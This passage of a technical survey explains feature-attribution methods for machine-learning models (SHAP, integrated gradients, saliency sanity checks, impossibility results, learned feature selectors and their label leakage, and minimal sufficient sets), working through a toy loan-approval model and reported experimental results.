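Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the scores. The second condition means that the job and the credit history get equal shares of the 4 points they contribute together.

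IG and Shapley values agree here because every term in the loan formula is a product of different features. Replacing 4ab with 4a²b would not change the score of any of the 16 possible applicants, so the Shapley values would stay the same. But IG from zero would give the job 8/3 and the credit history 4/3, because IG also depends on how the formula behaves for fractional inputs that no applicant can have.

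SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing Shapley values for predictive models. Its model-agnostic version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate to masked inputs as LIME does, but gives a mask that keeps m of the d features the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, m) · m · (d − m)]

where C(d, m) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. For the loan model, the result is 2a + 2b + 2c + 0.5d. The equally weighted fit in the previous section had the same slopes and an intercept of −1.

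Making the scores add up lowers fidelity. KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact when the applicant has both a job and a credit history, or neither, but is 2 points too high when the applicant has only one of them. Its R² over all 16 masks is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the equally weighted fit.

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all 2^d masks, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples masks, and other estimators sample orders in which features are added. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees, but it needs access to the trees. Sampling takes far more computation when each prediction requires many model runs. Wang and Jia describe classifiers that take a vote over 1,000 or more random subsets of the input. Explaining one such prediction with 1,000 altered inputs would take at least a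 million model runs.

### Five choices behind additive scores

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy from July 2026 sorts additive attribution methods by five mathematical choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP |
| Reference | Which input the method compares with | IG, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | IG |
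| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the method passes back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The last row covers methods that divide a network's output among the units of each earlier layer, working back to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the total constant from layer to layer. DeepLIFT does too, but it divides the difference between the output and a reference output. Both methods need access to the network's internals.

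Shapley's axioms do not determine any of these choices. They yield a single answer only after someone has chosen v, and that choice matters a lot, as the earlier example of the missing credit history showed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods across four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why the top k features may not be the best k

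A user who wants two features for the loan applicant has to choose from the same three-way tie as in LIME's equally weighted fit. Only the job and the credit history together preserve 4 points and the approval.

The tie is only part of the problem. If a home were worth 2.1 points, it would rank first, and every top-two list would include it. Such a list would preserve only 2.1 points, while the job and the credit history together would still preserve 4.

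A better scoring formula cannot solve this in general. In the original loan model, the best single feature to keep is the home, which is worth 2 points alone, while a job alone is worth nothing. The best pair is the job and the credit history. The top two features in any ranking include the top one, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

Redundant features cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that, under the either-or rule, a home adds 1.9 points and savings add nothing. The Shapley values are then 2 for the job, 2 for the credit history and 1.9 for the home. Keeping the top two features, the job and the credit history, preserves only 4 points, because the credit history adds nothing once the job is there. Keeping the job and the home would preserve 5.9. Sarpong and Commey cite similar counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who studied using Shapley values to select features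 for a whole model.

### Learned masks and random masks

Single pixels rarely matter much, so some methods for images search for a region. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi proposed learning a mask by optimisation. Their mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, and it blurs the parts with low values. The optimiser searches for a small blurred region that sharply lowers the network's score for its chosen class.

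A later version, extremal perturbations, has the user fix the size of the region in advance:

maximise f(m ⊗ x) subject to area(m) = A

Here m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, and A is the share of the image to keep. The method also requires the mask to be smooth, since otherwise the optimiser could pick scattered pixels that happen to raise the network's output. It adjusts the mask using the network's gradients, so it needs access to the network's internals.

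In principle, optimising the whole region at once avoids the problem with rankings. The best mask keeps the job and the credit history if it can keep two of the four loan features, and the home if it can keep only one. On a real image, however, the optimiser may not find the best region.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), needs only queries. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and records the network's score for each. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that keep it:

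importance_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1]

where M is a random mask and x ⊙ M is the masked image. The result is a heat map, and the user obtains a region by keeping its brightest part. If each loan feature stays with probability one half, the job, the credit history and the home all get 3.25 and the savings get 2.5. The three-way tie therefore remains, because RISE averages over masks and does not search for the best one. EnsembleSHAP uses a similar average for classifiers that vote over random subsets. The votes already exist, so Wang and Jia's explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds.

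Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that mask-based methods do better than SHAP and IG in many experiments, but that it has been hard to prove when they are reliable.

### Scrambling the network's weights

A saliency map may look convincing because it outlines the object in the photograph, but an edge detector could do that without using the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps with a normally trained network's. A method that explains what the network has learned should produce different maps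 in both tests.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even after every layer had random weights. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner.

The results for IG and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, the bird in one photograph was still recognisable, and the absolute values of the scores were still highly correlated with the originals. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

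Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, had already raised the issue of signs in *A Note about*, their reply to an earlier workshop version of the work. They also found a second cause of the high correlations. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives all of these pixels a score of exactly zero whatever the network's weights, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. Without those pixels, the correlation between unsigned scores dropped to about 0.4, which is what one gets by multiplying the same image by two unrelated lists of random numbers.

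In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned what a failure proves. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. This undermines the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, although the evidence is a set of example images and not a measured error rate.

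Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. First, the test favours noisy methods. A map of pure random noise gets an excellent result because two noise maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a lake surface, the layers above cannot respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In their own test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, IG and gradient × input.

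*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to the test. One averages out noise by sampling, and the other replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes. Masks passed the original test in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), where the maps grew less similar as more of the classifier's layers lost their trained weights.

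Researchers still use the test, mostly as a minimum check. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and randomised the entire network. The IG and RISE maps became almost uniform in all three cases tested, each with five random seeds. Randomising every layer avoids the problem of intact lower layers, but a noisy method could still pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of an image network. Maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Given Binder and colleagues' argument, that result justifies investigating SplitLRP further but isn't enough to reject it outright.

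### The impossibility theorem

People often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero score as a sign that the feature does not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither reading is safe for any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
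- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and IG have both properties. A model with one feature shows the problem with completeness. Suppose model A's score rises steadily with income, from 1 at $20,000 to 3 at $50,000, and keeps rising. Model B's score rises from 1 at $20,000 to 4 at $40,000 and then falls, passing 3 at $50,000. For an applicant who earns $50,000 and a baseline of $20,000, completeness requires an income attribution of 3 − 1 = 2 in both models, even though a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

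The theorem treats the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, and both refer to the worst case over all models considered. For any decision rule that sees only the attribution,

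specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some baseline values must lie outside the neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't cover the loan model, whose features are all 0 or 1. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. Linear models aren't, and SHAP and IG give the right answer for them.

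A worst-case theorem does not show whether the models people train cause this problem, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The main results concern changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which favours local methods over SHAP and IG, since those two compare the input with a baseline that may be far away.

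The theorem leaves several options. Gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes. A user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries detect a feature that matters with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the change to the feature and ε is the smallest effect worth detecting. With L = 1, a 5% change and a 1% effect, five queries find a single influential feature with a probability of 92%. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries, since the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

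The theorem rules out using Shapley values, without knowing more about the model, to predict what happens when a feature changes. It does not make them wrong as a way to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a separate result about correlated features, which applies to importance averaged over a whole dataset rather than to explanations of single predictions. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining a model with a new random seed can reverse their order. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across retrained models and order every pair of features. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. A strict cut-off at k features would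 force an arbitrary choice between tied features.

### SHAP scores checked against ablation and steering

Researchers can test attributions for a language model by changing the model's internal features and observing the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

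Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then set individual features inside GPT-2 to zero (ablation) or increased them (steering), and measured how far each intervention shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If the SHAP scores are faithful in this sense, intervening on features with larger scores should cause larger shifts.

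The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering for the 116 features that passed a filter. "Size" means the size of the effect regardless of its direction. An asterisk marks correlations that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
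| Linear probe, plain weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe, IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |

SHAP gave little information about which features mattered and none about whether they pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's own weights indicated direction much better. On the neural probe, SHAP, IG and gradient × input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlation with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

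SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions acted on GPT-2, so these correlations do not measure SHAP's errors alone. The SHAP values were exact for the linear probe, so the weak match there must have another cause, such as differences in how the probe and GPT-2 use the same features. The results also cover only one small model, one layer and one task. They are a reason not to treat a probe's attributions as an account of the underlying language model.

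The scores above are averages over many reviews. In a second test, on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with SHAP scores computed separately for each sentence. Among the features active in a sentence, the per-sentence scores were better at predicting the direction of an ablation's effect. For the linear probe, their correlation was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. They were no better at predicting the size of the effect, and for the neural probe they were clearly worse, with a correlation of 0.077 compared with 0.371.

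A third test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit to measure how well SHAP could identify the features whose activity the edit had changed. When the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP achieved an AUC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When the edit deleted the only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference had shifted in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

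## Training a network to choose the features

No single ranking of features gives the best set at every size, and searching for a set separately for each input is slow. Instance-wise feature selection trains a neural network, called the selector, on many inputs. The selector then selects a set of features for each new input in a single pass, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP query the black box thousands of times per input.

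### L2X and mutual information

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a selector called L2X. It looks for the k features that reveal most about the black box's output, as measured by mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S)] − E[log P(Y)]

Y is the black box's output, and X_S contains the values of the selected features. The second term does not depend on the selection, so L2X only has to maximise the first. For each input, the best set of features is the one whose values make the black box's output most probable.

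Suppose all 16 possible loan applicants are equally common. Four of them get the loan, so the chance of approval is 1/4 with no other information. Knowing that the applicant has a job raises it to 1/2, and knowing that they also have a credit history raises it to 1. Knowing only that they have a home and savings leaves it at 1/4. With k = 2, the best set for an approved applicant is therefore the job and the credit history.

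For a real model, P(Y | X_S) is unknown, so L2X trains a second network, the predictor, to estimate it. The predictor receives the input with every unselected feature set to zero and returns probabilities Q(Y | X_S). For any such Q,

E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

with equality when Q equals P. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Raising it raises the minimum that the mutual information can be, and L2X trains both networks to do so.

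Choosing a set poses another problem. A feature is either in or out, and gradients cannot pass through a choice of that kind. L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax. The selector gives each feature a probability p_i, and L2X computes

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

where the G_i are random noise. At a low temperature τ (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on one feature, but the weights still change smoothly with p_i. L2X draws k such lists of weights and keeps the largest weight for each feature, which gives a soft mask with at most about k features switched on.

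A training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs and the black box's output probabilities for them. L2X needs no true labels.
2. Run the selector, draw a soft mask for each input and multiply the input by it.
3. Run the predictor on the masked inputs.
4. Adjust both networks so that the predictor comes closer to the black box's outputs.

To explain a new input, L2X runs the selector without noise and returns the k features with the highest scores. A selector trained with k = 2 can score the features differently from one trained with k = 1, so the pair it chooses may not include the feature chosen with k = 1.

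In the main experiment, the black box was a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the ten words that L2X selected, it repeated its original prediction for over 90% of reviews. Crowd workers who saw the same ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% that earlier research found for people reading whole reviews. A network that told handwritten 3s from 8s repeated 95.8% of its predictions when given only four of each image's 49 patches.

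### Letting the number of features vary

A fixed k doesn't suit every input. Explaining a loan approval takes two features, but an applicant's lack of a job is enough to explain a refusal. With k = 2, L2X must add a second feature to the explanation of that refusal, even though it makes no difference. *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) also criticises L2X for being sensitive to the choice of k.

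Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the size of the set vary. Their selector gives every feature its own probability, and a separate random draw decides whether each feature stays. Gradients cannot pass through these draws, so INVASE trains the selector by trial and error, with a method from reinforcement learning called actor-critic. Each mask earns the reward

log Q(y | masked x) − log B(y | x) − λ · (number of features kept)

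The selector becomes more likely to repeat masks that get a high reward. Q is the predictor, and B is a baseline network that receives the whole input. Subtracting the baseline makes training less noisy without changing which selector is best. The last term is a penalty of λ for each selected feature, so a feature stays only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

Covert and colleagues point out that INVASE's predictor and baseline learn to predict the true labels. Trained this way, INVASE finds features that predict who repaid a loan. To explain a lender's model, the user has to train INVASE on that model's decisions instead.

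### How a selector can signal the answer

L2X and INVASE both score a set of features by how well the predictor performs with it. The predictor's input contains the values of the selected features, but it also reveals which features the selector chose. Because the two networks train together, the selector can learn to encode the output in its choice of features, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

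Suppose the selector picks the home feature for every applicant the loan model approves and the savings feature for every applicant it refuses, whatever their values. A special symbol marks the hidden features.

| Applicant has | Decision | Predictor sees | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, credit history, home, savings | Approved | Home: yes | Approve |
| Job, credit history | Approved | Home: no | Approve |
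| Job, home, savings | Refused | Savings: yes | Refuse |
| Job, home | Refused | Savings: no | Refuse |

The predictor only has to learn to predict "approved" whenever the home feature is visible and "refused" whenever the savings feature is visible. It is then right for all 16 applicants while seeing one feature for each, although neither feature affects the decision. Someone who knew only whether an applicant owned a home could do no better than always guess "refused", which is right for 12 of the 16.

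In symbols, the selection leaks information when

P(Y | x_S) ≠ P(Y | x_S, the selector chose S)

For an applicant who owns a home, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1. L2X's objective uses the left side, but a predictor trained on the selector's choices learns the right side.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this kind of code is the best solution to the training problem under fairly ordinary conditions. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector penalized for each feature it picks will pick at most one per input at the optimum. In their experiments on handwritten digits, L2X learned such a code and reached 96.0% accuracy across all ten classes from a single pixel per image.

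A subtler code leaves out a feature that the model uses. For an approved applicant, the selector could show only the job, and the predictor could learn that a visible job with the value "yes" means the hidden credit history is also "yes". If the applicant has no credit history, the selector shows that feature instead. Every prediction is still correct, but the explanation for an approved applicant never includes the credit history.

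### Training the predictor on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues fix this by training the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. Such masks carry no information about the answer, so the predictor must learn from the feature values alone. Their method, REAL-X, trains its selector against this predictor and penalizes each selected feature, as INVASE does. They also use a separately trained network of the same kind, EVAL-X, to test other methods' selections.

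The older ways of testing a selection have weaknesses that EVAL-X avoids. Running the original black box on masked inputs gives it data unlike its training data, and training a new model on the selected features lets that model learn the code. The results on handwritten digits show how much the choice of test matters:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
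| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the pixels L2X chose contained almost no usable information. INVASE's accuracy probably dropped partly because it trained poorly on images and chose much the same pixels for every digit.

Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Although the sample was small, REAL-X came out well ahead, with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

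REAL-X is harder to train than the methods it replaces, because its predictor must handle every possible subset of features. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues argue in *Explainability as statistical inference* (2023) that filling in the missing features with a constant makes training harder still, because the ideal predictor then has sudden jumps that a neural network struggles to learn. They instead fill in several random draws of plausible values and average the predictions. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of clothing, and only the digit determined the label. When the selector could keep about 10% of the image, it picked fewer pixels from the clothing picture with random draws than with constant filling, including REAL-X's version.

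A good EVAL-X result does not rule out every kind of leak. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of film reviews by picking words associated with the predicted label, using nothing else from the model. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy from ten words per review. Random masks prevent a selector from encoding the label in the positions of the words it picks, but the selector can still pick only words that support one label. If a review contains both "superb" and "boring", showing only "superb" will lead readers to guess "positive". L2X's result with crowd workers is open to the same objection, because people can infer the predicted label from one-sided words whether or not those words influenced the model.

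### Hide&Seek

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, go back to training the selector and predictor together, but change how features disappear. Their selector gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

where x is the feature's real value and x̂ is a value drawn at random from the same column. With an income of $50,000, a random draw of $20,000 and m = 0.8, the predictor sees $44,000. Because m varies smoothly, gradients reach the selector directly, without INVASE's trial and error. A penalty on the average of m starts near zero and grows during training, so the networks learn to predict well before they have to economise. A feature counts as selected if its m exceeds 0.5.

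Ellinson and colleagues also prove a more general result about leakage involving switch features, which affect the output only through the range they fall in, such as whether a temperature is above or below 20 °C. If blanks stand for hidden features, the selector can hide the switch whenever it falls in one range, and the predictor can infer that range from the blank. The predictions stay the same and the set of selected features is smaller, so this scores better on the training objective than the correct selection. When the two ranges are equally likely, the selector can leave out the switch half of the time without changing the predictions.

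Random replacement removes the blank that such a code relies on. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if every m is exactly 0 or 1 and the method draws each replacement value conditionally on the features that stay. As they run it, the method meets neither condition, because its masks are fractional and it draws each feature independently.

The argument also wrongly assumes that the hidden set is fixed in advance, when the selector chooses it after processing the input. Suppose half of all applicants own a home, independently of their other features. The selector could keep an approved applicant's home value only if it is "yes", keep a refused applicant's only if it is "no", and redraw it at random otherwise. After the redraws, 3/4 of approved applicants would appear to own a home, compared with 1/4 of refused ones, so an irrelevant feature would help predict the decision.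 Training may not produce this strategy, but replacing hidden values at random does not rule it out.

The evidence against leakage in Hide&Seek is therefore experimental. Ellinson and colleagues used artificial datasets in which the sign of one feature decides which of two formulas produces the label. Over 20 runs, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified this switch feature a median of 100% of the time. INVASE identified it about 51% of the time, almost exactly what the theorem suggests, and L2X about 58%. The next table shows the share of relevant features that each method found and the share of its selected features that were irrelevant.

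| Method | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99% / 4% | 97% / 3% | 98% / 4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 98% / 15% | 88% / 9% | 91% / 4% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | 90% / 4% | 83% / 1% | 90% / 9% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| L2X | 44% / 65% | 53% / 57% | 53% / 47% | 3 seconds |

Leakage explains INVASE's lower recall. When Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switch by hand, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the relevant features on all three datasets. The L2X figures are less reliable. On data that Jethani and colleagues generated from the same formulas as dataset 4, L2X recovered 78.5% of the relevant features, so its result depends heavily on settings such as k.

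Hide&Seek's advantage was less consistent on records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose features are strongly correlated. The same artificial formulas generated the labels, so the relevant features were known. The customer's age acted as the switch. The F1 score combines the two error rates, and 100 is perfect.

| Formula for the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no switch | 99 | 100 | 86 |
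| 2, no switch | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| 3, no switch | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| 4, with switch | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| 5, with switch | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| 6, with switch | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE did as well as Hide&Seek or better when the same features mattered for every customer, and Hide&Seek did better when they differed between customers. Even then, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant, so a lender could not safely send them to an applicant as the reasons for a refusal.

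### Informative features and causes

Even without leakage, a set of features can be informative about the output without containing the features the model uses. Suppose that everyone with a credit history also has savings, and nobody else does. Job and savings then predict the loan decision as well as job and credit history do, so both pairs have the same mutual information with the decision. But the model does not use savings, so changing them never changes its decision, while removing an applicant's credit history can.

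Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, therefore train a selector to find the features with the greatest causal effect on the output. They measure the effect of a set S by

I(X_S; Y | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X)

where H is uncertainty and X_rest are the features outside S. The best set is the one whose removal leaves the most uncertainty about the output. This formula measures causal strength only if the features are independent of each other, which Panda and colleagues assume for patches of an image. In the loan example, the savings would still reveal the missing credit history, so the formula would give the credit history an effect of zero.

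Their training procedure avoids this problem because it sets the chosen features to zero and runs the black box itself on the result. Zeroing the credit history turns an approval into a refusal, while zeroing the savings doesn't change the decision. The black box also can't learn a code, because it stays fixed during training. However, its response to zeroed patches may reflect how unusual the image has become.

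The improvement over L2X was modest. With four patches per image, the black box repeated its prediction for 95.3% of handwritten 3s and 8s, compared with 94.2% for L2X. On photographs of birds and trucks with 20% of the pixels kept, the figures were 60% and 51%, and L2X's figure varied by about 13 percentage points between runs. Neither photograph result is far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

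The model that a selector explains also depends on how the selector was trained, as Senetaire and colleagues point out. A selector and predictor trained together on true labels form a new model, and the selected features describe that model. If they are trained on a black box's outputs, as in L2X, the predictor imitates the black box but may use different features. Only a selector trained with the black box as its predictor is tested directly against the black box. Even this training optimises an average over many inputs and gives no guarantee for any one of them, unlike methods that search for a set of features proven to fix a particular prediction. A user can still query the black box with the selected features changed, and then with the others changed, to see which changes affect the output.

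## Finding the smallest set of features that fixes or flips a prediction

A method that searches for a feature set separately for each input can test each candidate set against the model, unlike a trained selector. Some of these methods also give a proof of their result.

A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values, even when others change. A flipping set, also called a contrastive or counterfactual explanation, is a set of features that can reverse the prediction if their values change.

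For the loan applicant with all four features, the smallest sufficient set is the job and the credit history, since approval depends only on those two. Losing either one reverses the approval, so each is a smallest flipping set by itself.

The sizes are reversed for an applicant who has only a home and savings. One feature is enough to fix the refusal, since lacking either a job or a credit history guarantees it, but flipping the refusal to an approval requires adding both.

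A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every flipping set. Otherwise all the features in some flipping set would be free to change, and the prediction could flip. This is why the approved applicant's sufficient set needs both the job and the credit history.

### What the other features may do

"Sufficient" can mean three things, depending on which values the other features may take. In the table, S is the set, f is the model's decision, x is the input and τ is a threshold such as 0.95.

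| Other features take | Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One reference value each, r | f(x_S, r_rest) = f(x) | One query |
| Random values, Z | P[f(x_S, Z_rest) = f(x)] ≥ τ | Many random queries |
| Any allowed values, z | f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every z | A proof, or a check of every case |

The condition on every allowed value implies the other two, provided the reference and the random values are allowed, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the reference is a person with only a credit history. Adding the applicant's job gives 4 points, so the job alone is sufficient against this reference. But if every feature is drawn evenly at random, the model approves only half of the people with a job, so some values of the other features lead to a refusal.

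The loan model is an easy case for an all-zeros reference because no feature lowers the score. Zero is therefore the worst value each feature can take, and a set that passes against this reference passes for every completion.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun and colleagues measure decision sparsity with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which uses a single reference, such as a typical member of the population. They treat the masks as corners of a hypercube, with an edge between any two masks that differ in one feature. The person and the reference are at opposite corners, and the model must classify them differently.

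SEV+ is the smallest number of the person's values that one must copy into the reference to get the person's prediction, which is the size of the smallest sufficient set against that reference. SEV− is the smallest number that one must reset to the reference to change that prediction, which is the size of the smallest flipping set. For the approved loan applicant and a reference of all zeros, SEV+ is 2 and SEV− is 1.

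A breadth-first search finds both values. It tests every corner one step from the start, then every corner two steps away, and so on, until the prediction changes. With 20 features, searching two steps deep takes at most 210 queries and searching four steps deep takes up to 6,195, so the search is fast only when the value is small. For boosted decision trees, the median SEV− search took 0.014 seconds on German Credit and 0.16 seconds on the home-equity data, where the search has to go deeper.

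On German Credit, four ordinary models with accuracies of 73% to 76% had an average SEV+ of 1.00 to 1.10. So replacing one feature value of a typical person with that of a person classed as a bad risk was nearly always enough for the typical person to be classed as a bad risk too.

Searching for the smallest set also gave shorter explanations than ranking the features. For boosted trees trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, Sun and colleagues reset features in the order of their LIME or SHAP scores until the prediction flipped. They had to reset about half of the features on average, more than with SEV−.

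They also trained models to have a low SEV. Their general method, All-Opt, adds a term to the usual training loss. For SEV+, the term is

−average of min(max_j g(r with feature j taken from x), T)

where g is the predicted probability, r is the reference, T is the decision threshold and the average covers the training examples with a positive prediction. The term rewards the model if at least one of the person's values is enough to move the reference across the threshold. The cap at T removes any reward for going further. Another penalty keeps the reference itself on the negative side.

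For linear models, an alternative called Vol-Opt uses a formula for the volume of the region where SEV+ is 2 or more. This volume is proportional to the product of |s/β_j| over all features, where s is the model's raw score at the reference and β_j is the coefficient of feature j. Each factor is the distance feature j would have to move from the reference to flip the prediction by itself, so shrinking the product makes it easier for a single feature to do so.

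Both methods produce linear models like the one mentioned earlier for the census income data, with an SEV+ of 1 for every positive prediction. All-Opt achieved the same result with boosted trees and a neural network. Sun and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy, but the neural network took between two and just over three times as long to train.

Some decision rules cannot have an SEV+ of 1. The loan model requires both a job and a credit history, so training could reach that value only by changing whom the lender approves. If this requirement reflects who repays, the change would reduce the model's accuracy.

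Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from the explanations of a linear COMPAS model. At first, 34% of the positive predictions had no explanation, because no change to the remaining features flipped them. Training reduced this share to 3% and the average number of changed features from 3.20 to 1.28, but lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. Excluding features can also hide a model's bias, because if age drives a prediction, an explanation that isn't allowed to mention age will list other features.

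The choice of reference has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues criticise DiCE, a method that searches more freely for inputs with a different prediction. For one person who the model predicted would reoffend, DiCE raised the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, while SEV− lowered the number of prior crimes from 2 to 1. DiCE's change is useless as advice, but the model did give the lower-risk prediction when the number of juvenile crimes was raised to five. An auditor would want to know about that fault, and a search that only moves values towards one sensible reference would miss it.

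### Sufficient Input Subsets

Breadth-first search is out of the question for an image with hundreds of pixels. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a greedy search instead. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), replaces removed features with their averages and looks for small sets that keep the model's output at or above a threshold τ:

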